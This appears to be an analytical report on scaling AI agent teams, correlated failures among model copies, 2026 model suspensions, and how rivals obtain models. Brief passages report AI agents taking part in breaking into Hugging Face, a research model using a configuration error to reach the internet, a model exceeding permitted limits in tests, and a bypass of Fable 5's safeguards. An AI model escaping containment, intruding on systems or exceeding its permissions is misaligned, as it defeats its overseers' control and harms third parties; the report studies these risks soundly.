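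Amdahl's law, which computer scientists originally used for machines with several processors, gives an upper limit on what dividing a job can achieve. Let p be the share of the work that agents can do at the same time, and s the number of agents. The remaining share, 1 − p, has to happen in sequence. If one agent takes an hour, s agents take (1 − p) + p/s hours, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

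(The weak-link formula for the whole economy has the same algebra when σ is 0.5.)

| Share of work that agents can do in parallel | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

At p = 0.9, ten agents work 5.3 times as fast as one, but going from 10 to 1,000 agents multiplies output by only 1.9. That corresponds to an exponent b of about 0.14, far below 0.5, the value at which returns to total compute stop increasing when training and inference trade one for one.

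*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks that together made up a mathematics library, a data analysis or an image drawn in code. In the most parallel version 18 of the subtasks were independent, in the mixed version 10 formed a chain, and in the most serial version 16 depended on one another. The parallel share of the work, p, was therefore 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Under the law, five agents could be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one.

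The more parallel jobs gained more, as the law predicts. The typical speed-up on the most parallel jobs was 2.2, significantly below the limit, mainly because teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of it. Only teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall short. No team had more than five agents, so the speed-up of 9.9 for a thousand agents is calculated rather than measured.

In those runs the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, and the median speed-up across all versions was 1.36. When the agents had to divide the work themselves, the median fell to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote work that others had finished, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. One advantage of letting agents choose their work was that a slow agent held up the others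 less.

Teams also use more tokens. On the most serial jobs, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many as a single agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast. A country short of chips would have to give up several other jobs to finish one of these slightly sooner.

### When to split a fixed amount of compute

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance of one agent with that of several agents given the same total compute. The study ran 260 combinations of nine models, six tests and five arrangements: a single agent, a team whose members worked alone, a team with a manager, a team that discussed the problem as equals, and a team with both a manager and discussion. The table gives the average score of a single agent and the relative change with the best and worst type of team.

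| Test | Single agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change was −0.3 per cent, but the effect varied by task. In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third studied its operations. Making an object in Minecraft took a few steps in a fixed order, and extra agents mostly looked up things the first one already knew. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Of the study's general patterns, this one held up best under stricter statistical checks.

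Because the budget was fixed, these results apply only partly to a country that is adding chips. Each team member had less compute than the single agent the team was compared with, so the study shows when splitting compute is wasteful, but not what extra compute would achieve. The teams whose members worked alone were also at a disadvantage, because the system joined their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.

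The main comparison used at most four agents. In a side test with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer when its agents worked as equals. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall when one to eight copies of a model took turns in a discussion. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61 per cent with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight, even though filler text kept the total length the same. But they asked only 17 questions, three times each, so the drop from four agents to eight was four answers out of 51.

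### Why copies repeat each other's errors

Copies of a model share its weights, so they also share its false beliefs and gaps in knowledge. Their answers to the same question can still differ, because models choose their tokens partly at random, but a given answer is as likely from one copy as from another. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 1,000 copies will almost certainly choose that answer, and adding more copies makes this even more likely.

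Effective team size measures how much this overlap costs. Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance v, and let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The average of their estimates has variance

v × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N

If the errors were independent, M agents would achieve a variance of v / M. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size:

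M = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

At r = 0.3, ten agents count as 2.7 independent ones and a hundred count as 3.3. The limit for any number of agents is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. At r = 0.01, a hundred agents would count as 50. Once a team has a few agents, making them less alike helps far more than adding more of them.

The correlation need not stay the same as a team grows. In Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, it equals c × N^(−β), which turns the formula into

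M = N / (1 + c × (N − 1) × N^(−β))

If β is 0, effective team size can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, effective team size keeps growing, roughly as N^β / c, and if β is 1 or more it grows in proportion to N. (Maximilien Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people pulling together each pulled less hard as the group grew.)

Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 agents answer difficult test questions, see each other's answers and revise their own. After these debates, β was close to zero on all three tests, so the teams hit a ceiling. The table compares copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with equal mixtures of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. The ceilings are calculated as 1/c.

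| Test | Ceiling for copies of one model | Ceiling for three mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions at college level | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 1.2 | 1.8 |

On the arithmetic problems, 30 copies that only reviewed their own answers counted as about 6 agents, while 30 that debated counted as 1.8. Accuracy rose from about 10 per cent to 26–28 per cent in both cases, so debate made the copies more alike without improving accuracy more than self-review did. Showing agents answers to unrelated questions preserved as much variety as self-review, which suggests that the gain came from reconsidering their answers and not from what other agents contributed.

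These numbers count how many different answers a team gives, so a low number doesn't necessarily mean the team did badly. Thirty agents that all give the right answer count as one. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B answered 87 per cent of the college-level questions correctly by itself, and five copies of it counted as 1.02 agents. But a separate measure, based only on whether answers were right or wrong, also reached a ceiling. Bertalanič and Fortuna write that independent samples are uncorrelated by construction, but this contradicts their own data, in which copies that had not yet communicated already had a ceiling of about 1.1 on the college-level questions.

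When fitted to teams of two, three and five agents, the formula predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5 to 12 per cent, depending on the model family. But most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the same values are less certain to apply to the best models.

### Two different agents against sixteen copies

Mixing models can save a lot of compute. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. Sixteen identical agents that voted on their answers scored 65.3 per cent on average, while two agents with different models and instructions scored 67.7 per cent. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as mathematician or logician, helped much less, and it took eight of these copies to match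 the sixteen identical agents.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the mixed pair, because the 65.3 per cent is an average over three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) run separately, and a team made up only of the best one might have scored higher. Still, the best mixed team of any size scored 76.9 per cent, while identical agents never averaged more than 65.5, a gap large enough to suggest that the diversity itself helped.

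A small test by Kim and colleagues suggests the opposite. Of the 13 mixed teams doing web research, those with a manager scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams whose members worked as equals scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger members. These teams combined strong and weak models, whereas the small models in the voting study were broadly similar in size. Mixing probably helps when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes, and does little when it means replacing a good model with a poor one.

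A large team needs models with different weaknesses, which copying can't supply. Running another copy of the best model takes only inference compute, but creating a different model of equal quality takes another training run, which adds to the fixed cost F(q).

### Keeping the best of many attempts

Variation between agents is useful when a program can score every attempt and only the best one matters. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ (here a measure of their spread, not the elasticity of substitution) and follow a bell curve, the expected best of N independent attempts is

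μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) depends only on the number of attempts.

| Attempts, N | a(N) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies requires adding ten times as many copies as the last and improves the result by less. But an increase in the copies' mean performance improves the result by the full amount at every budget, which favours a better model or a better way for the copies to work together.

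In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to organise 100 agents. They chose 12 long tasks with automatic scoring and gave the agents 12 hours on each. The tasks included speeding up code for AI chips, finding the source of groundwater pollution, designing a load-bearing structure, exploiting a flaw in a web browser and putting a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. They worked alone or in teams, and each team shared a forum where members could post results.

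Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average score was 27 per cent higher. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, the ten teams beat it by 8 to 30 per cent.

On one of the machine-learning tasks, for example, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. By the formula, the best of 100 agents should score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7, and the best of ten teams should score 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. This is a predicted advantage of 13 per cent for the teams, and the measured advantage was 17 per cent. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so it gains nothing from variation, and its members tend to copy each other until they all pursue the same solution.

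Sharing information clearly helped these agents, while debating test questions had achieved little, probably because these agents' solutions were scored automatically. An agent that read about a new best solution on the forum could see from its score that it was better, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted such a solution within ten minutes. In a debate over a test question, an agent can see only that others disagree with it.

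On the three tasks tested, teams did worse than agents working alone when a manager replaced the forum. Assigned work did beat self-organisation in the coding experiment, but those agents were editing shared files, while each agent here had its own copy of the task and couldn't overwrite anyone else's work. The workers also had to wait for the manager and could not see each other's findings.

### A cheap team against a frontier model

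Wang and colleagues also compared their teams with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs much more to run. A Qwen team of ten cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. On the eight tasks where they could compare five GPT-5.6 Sol agents with as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy, the Qwen teams won on four.

One of the four was the mathematical proof. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat a single Qwen team, but for the price of five such agents the researchers could run eight Qwen teams. The best of the eight teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best of the five agents. The larger model's scores varied little from run to run, so more runs raised its best score only a little, while the best Qwen score kept rising as teams were added.

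The result shows that quantity can sometimes make up for quality, but only at market prices. The researchers priced Qwen by the cost of renting chips and GPT-5.6 Sol by what OpenAI charges per token, which includes the company's profit margin. OpenAI, or a government that owned both models, would get a different comparison if it ran them on its own chips.

The comparison also depends on automatic scoring. Without it, somebody has to work out which of eight teams has the best answer, and the agents lose the feedback they used to decide which discoveries to copy. Most strategy, policy and scientific judgement has no automatic scorer. Each task also had only 10 or 11 team runs, so the results for ten teams amount to little more than a single sample.

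### The dispute over AI researchers

These results matter most for AI research. If a better model can run as thousands of researchers who produce an even better model, a small lead could grow quickly. Whether this happens depends on how much more researchers speed up progress in a field.

In an October 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents help solve many problems quickly but add little ability to solve harder ones. He reads the evidence from larger teams as showing logarithmic returns or worse, meaning that each doubling of the number of agents adds no more than the previous one did. He accepts that the experiments are few and imperfect.

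People who expect AI progress to accelerate assume that additional researchers add much more. According to Naam, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought use an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues assume that doubling research labour speeds up software progress by a factor of about 2.6. The table shows the effect of ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many researchers, under each assumption.

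| Assumption | Effect of 1,024 times as many researchers |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2.6 times per doubling | 14,000 times faster |
| Eth and Davidson, 2 times per doubling | 1,024 times faster |
| Power law with an exponent of 0.5 | 32 times faster |
| Power law with an exponent of 0.1 | 2 times faster |
| Logarithmic, with each doubling adding 10 per cent of the original speed | 2 times faster |

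In Erdil and Besiroglu's research equation, the parameter λ measures this effect. Eth and Davidson's assumption corresponds to λ = 1, and that of Chan and colleagues to about 1.4, which means that the average researcher becomes more productive as the field grows. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the equation gives

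growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − φ)

where φ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than φ and slows down if it is smaller. With logarithmic returns, extra researchers eventually fail to keep up with any positive φ, however small, so the loop slows down.

The experiments on agents don't settle the value of λ. They mostly measure how well a group does on one problem within a few hours, but a research field has many problems, and different teams can work on different ones. Even if returns on each problem were logarithmic, twice as many teams could still produce close to twice as many results across the field. λ would then be closer to Eth and Davidson's assumption than Naam's curves suggest.

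But there are good reasons to expect λ to be below 1. Copies of one model are likely to propose similar ideas, so many would duplicate each other's work. AI researchers also need chips for experiments, so adding researchers without adding chips would leave fewer chips for each. Some results depend on earlier ones, so part of the work is serial in Amdahl's sense and can't be split among copies. Assuming 2.6 times per doubling requires strong evidence that these losses are small and that something else more than makes up for them.

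Returns to parallel work may also change as models improve, and Epoch AI has asked how fast the ability to use parallel effort is growing. The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that discussion only hurt the performance of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while models with about 70 billion could benefit from a few extra agents. But in the debates on test questions, copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model were more alike than copies of the 7-billion one. Better models may be better at dividing work but gain less from hearing another copy's opinion.

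### The Navier–Stokes run

The most striking case for large groups of agents is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which it announced in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether they always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. By Naam's account, about 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time for 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as 440 people work in a year.

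If the proof is correct, the run shows that a large group of agents can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It provides much less evidence about how much the last 9,000 agents added. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents, preferably several times. A better model might have succeeded with far fewer agents, and a single success doesn't show how many similar runs would fail.

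A success like this one is consistent with steeply diminishing returns. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the decisive idea. A hundred agents would have a 2 per cent chance of finding it, and 10,000 would have an 86 per cent chance. The same increase in agents raises the expected best score by only 1.3 standard deviations under the best-of-N formula. But a small gain in the best attempt can turn failure into success when a problem has a fixed threshold and a reliable way to check the answer. Copies of one model are not independent, however, so the real gain from running 10,000 of them would probably be smaller.

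For now, the proof is best treated as a claimed solution. OpenAI's announcement is not independent verification, and neither the number of agents nor the length of the run is evidence that the proof is right. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires a solution to be published and generally accepted by mathematicians, with at least two years between publication and any award. The proof cannot meet that standard by the end of 2026.

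## Faults that all copies share

A shared flaw limits what a team of copies can achieve, and it can also disable every copy at once. Tank losses are closer to independent, because a mine that destroys one Tiger leaves the next one unharmed. They aren't fully independent, since tanks of one type share a design. Most of the breakdowns among the first Panthers at Kursk came from such shared faults.

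### A thousand units with a 1 per cent risk

Suppose one country has 1,000 tanks, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. Another country has 1,000 copies of a model with a shared flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of disabling all of them on a given day. Both countries lose an average of ten units a day, but the first will almost never lose more than 25 in one day, while the second could lose all 1,000.

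| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance of losing more than 20 | under 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | 1 in 10^2000 | 1% |
| Chance of losing none | 1 in 23,000 | 99% |

Most real cases fall between these extremes. If N units each fail with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two units' failures, the number of failures has variance

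N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × r)

The last bracket also appears in the formula for effective team size. With 1,000 units, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4.

Whether the shared flaw is worse depends on how many units the country needs. If it needs 900, enough tanks will practically always work, while the copies will fall short on three or four days a year. But if a job needs every unit to work, the tanks will complete it on one day in 23,000 and the copies on 99 days in 100.

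The example also treats the flaw as bad luck, when an enemy could search for it. An enemy who finds a way to disable one tank still has to reach the other 999, but an enemy who finds a request that makes one copy fail can send it to all of them. A large fleet of copies gives enemies more reason to search, so the 1 per cent figure may rise.

### How alike the errors are

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

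Copies of a language model can make different errors, because their answers are partly random. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of institutions that share a model as perfectly correlated, which is too strong for language models. According to the evaluation organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. This suggests that copies act alike but not identically.

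*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on questions about common misconceptions, the correlation for four small open-weight models averaged 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Part of the cause was preference optimisation, a late stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. The comparison is convincing because it uses the same model before and after preference optimisation, although questions about misconceptions may make all the correlations higher than they would be on other questions.

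In the largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. They counted how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, where random choice would give 33 per cent. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

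Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independence looks like and on which models and questions one compares. This weakens the claim that models agree too much, but it matters less to someone planning for failures, since two models that give the same tempting wrong answer fail together whatever the reason.

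In a simulated job market, Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. Random ranking would have left about 0.3 per cent of applicants without an interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none, though some of these were probably unsuitable, since all the firms used the same job description. In a related simulation of hiring, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models, even though these were more alike than randomly selected ones, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

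### When different models write the same program

Software engineers tried to make versions of a program fail independently long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a majority vote among the versions decides each output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

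Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entrance test. On 429 of a million random inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many made the same geometry mistake of using the circle that passes through three points where the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them.

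Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Another 18 programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs each, apparently because of the shared mistake. Voting did little to correct this mistake. If all 18 made it, 38 per cent of single programs had the fault, and 31 per cent of groups still voted wrongly because at least two of their three members had it.

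Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs written by different models gave 43 to 44 per cent of the reliability gain that would have come if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting gave only 24 to 27 per cent. Asking a model to work in a different style made almost no difference.

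In this study, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. This appears to contradict the leaderboard results, but the two studies measured different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same tests. Weak models share simple programming mistakes that strong ones avoid. Neither study included the most capable models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those are becoming more alike.

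### Three interruptions in 2026

Doubts about a model's safety can also stop every copy of it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

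According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that less capable models, including competitors', could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The company has an interest in playing down the danger, but however serious it was, every copy went out of service because of a doubt about one behaviour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned with a new safeguard the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

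If this happened once a year, the model would be available 95 per cent of the time, far better than the 65 to 70 per cent of Tigers that were operational on average late in the war. But a commander with 100 Tigers could plan on roughly 65 working, while Fable 5's copies were either all available or all unavailable.

In September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, which puts the start of the 11-day pause at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that internal use of the models resumed on the same day as training.

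OpenAI used the pause to fix weaknesses in its research systems, and it barred internet access during frontier training. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

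A developer can also leave a model running and restrict what people may do with it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after a pause. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes the pause to OpenAI's safety protocols. The general release refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced a version for authorised security research, described in its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* says this version went first to selected customers of a programme, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all the programme's approved customers over the following weeks.

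By early November, OpenAI had loosened the restriction for vetted users without ending it. For this kind of work, the number of useful copies depends on how many people have permission, no matter how many chips are free. Some security researchers object that limits on defenders' separate tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

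A suspension stops the copies but leaves the chips intact. Their owner can load another model's weights and keep working, so it loses only the difference in quality between its best model and its second best. By contrast, a country whose tanks all have the same fault cannot quickly convert them into another type.

### One correction for every copy

Perfect copying also makes repairs faster. Suppose engineers need D days to develop a repair for N tanks, and workshops can refit w tanks a day. The last tank is ready after

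D + N / w

days. With 1,000 tanks and room for 20 a day, refitting adds 50 days. For a model the second term nearly disappears, because the owner can change the weights or the safeguards for all copies together. A large fleet also meets a rare fault sooner, and the owner has to find it only once.

Fable 5's new safeguard was a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says that it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and every user got it on the day the model returned. But it also flags harmless coding requests more often for every user, and the flagged requests then go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

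International Business Times' *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* reports that one group's debugging score for Fable 5 fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the change. Nobody has independently verified this, and the group attributed the drop to the requests that the classifier had diverted. A developer can limit the damage from a bad repair by giving it to a few users first, but the other users then have the original fault for longer.

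Developers can also correct a model through training. OpenAI says that it included a simulation of an earlier incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, and that the model went outside its permitted limits in 0.07 per cent of test runs without deployment safety instructions, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor. The figures are the company's own. The new model also has a different base, so the extra training may not explain the whole improvement.

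These corrections reach only the copies the developer controls. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, or stolen a secret one, can keep running the uncorrected version.

### What independence costs

A country can reduce the risk of losing all its copies at once by running two models, but the second is usually worse. Suppose the better model completes 80 per cent of its tasks and the other 70 per cent, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of suspension on a given day. If half the chips run each model, the daily chance of losing all copies falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, while the chance of losing exactly one model is about 2 per cent. The average loss of copies is still 1 per cent. On a normal day, the country produces about 6 per cent less than it would by running only the better model.

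Keeping the second model in reserve is much cheaper, since storing its weights costs almost nothing. The country runs only the better model and switches to the second if it has to, so it accepts the lower quality on one day in 100. This works for a suspension, because everybody notices it, provided the switch is quick enough.

A reserve model doesn't help with an error that nobody has noticed. A different model must already be running so that disagreements between the two can reveal the error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model is unlikely to detect or test for the kinds of security flaw it tends to write. A developer could therefore write code with its best model and test that code with another company's model, which gives up less quality than splitting all the work between them.

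Simply combining the outputs of two models can lower quality even when both models are good. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the most reliable pair of models produced correct programs 97 per cent of the time under majority voting, while the better of the two produced them 98 per cent of the time alone. Using more randomness in place of a second model can also lower quality. When Begin and colleagues raised the randomness of one small model enough to cut the correlation between its copies from 0.85 to 0.21, its accuracy fell from 71 to 62 per cent.

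Different models also fail together if they rely on the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives a corrupted search index and a shared tool as examples. If three models from three companies all read the same false sensor report, their agreement adds very little evidence that the report is true.

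## How rivals obtain the same model

Cheap copying helps a rival as much as the owner. When the Red Army captured a Tiger, it gained only one tank, but a country that obtains an AI model's weights can run as many copies as its chips allow. Even a developer that keeps its weights secret cannot fully stop a rival from copying the model's behavior.

| Route | What the rival gains | What it still lacks |
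|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The exact model, at once | The data, code and staff behind it |
| Distillation | Much of the model's ability, in a model of its own | Breadth, and any model the developer keeps private |
| Open-weight release | The exact model, free | The better models that developers keep closed |
| Independent rediscovery | The method | The time and compute for experiments and training |

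None of these routes supplies chips.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the developer's model without paying for any of its training. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could transfer 500 gigabytes, the size of Kimi K2.6's weights, in about 11 hours.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, lists 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing its employees and exploiting flaws in its software. It also describes five levels of security, the highest of which is intended to stop the most capable states. Laboratories still had gaps two years later. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 followed a configuration error that let a model out through a connection that shouldn't have existed, and a spy could use such a connection to get in.

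Stolen weights also go out of date. They come without the training data or the engineers who know which experiments failed, so the thief has no sure way to build the next model. The thief can still train the stolen model further and use copies of it for AI research.

### Training on another model's answers

A company can distill a competitor's model by collecting its answers through a public service, without breaking in. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI made similar allegations in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, and that DeepSeek had not commented on them publicly. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that American developers are also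 accused of training on other people's work without permission.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic says that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

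Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, Moonshot's exchanges would total 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek's about 1.2 billion. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, so MiniMax's campaign was clearly large enough to matter. DeepSeek's looks small by comparison, but Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers, which may take fewer tokens to be useful.

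The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. China rejects the allegations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic, for example, competes with these companies and cites the alleged distillation to argue for controls on chip exports.

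Published tests give a better idea of how much ability carries over. The table shows how R1 and three smaller models distilled from it scored on competition mathematics (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
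| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller distilled models keep most of the original model's ability in mathematics but lose much of its ability in science. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. The follower also has to do its own training by trial and error, because training on copied answers is unlikely to be enough for reasoning across many kinds of task.

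A developer can stop rivals from distilling its best model directly by keeping the model to itself, but it then loses the revenue from customers who would have paid for it. If it sells the model widely, banning suspicious accounts won't fully prevent distillation, because Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy logs of conversations from legitimate users.

### Open weights and rediscovery

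When a company releases a model's weights, every country can get the same file, including countries that could never have trained the model, and nobody can take it back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that no one monitors. The supply of open models depends on whether developers choose to release their weights, and companies such as Meta and Alibaba have wavered on this.

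A rival may not need the newest model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

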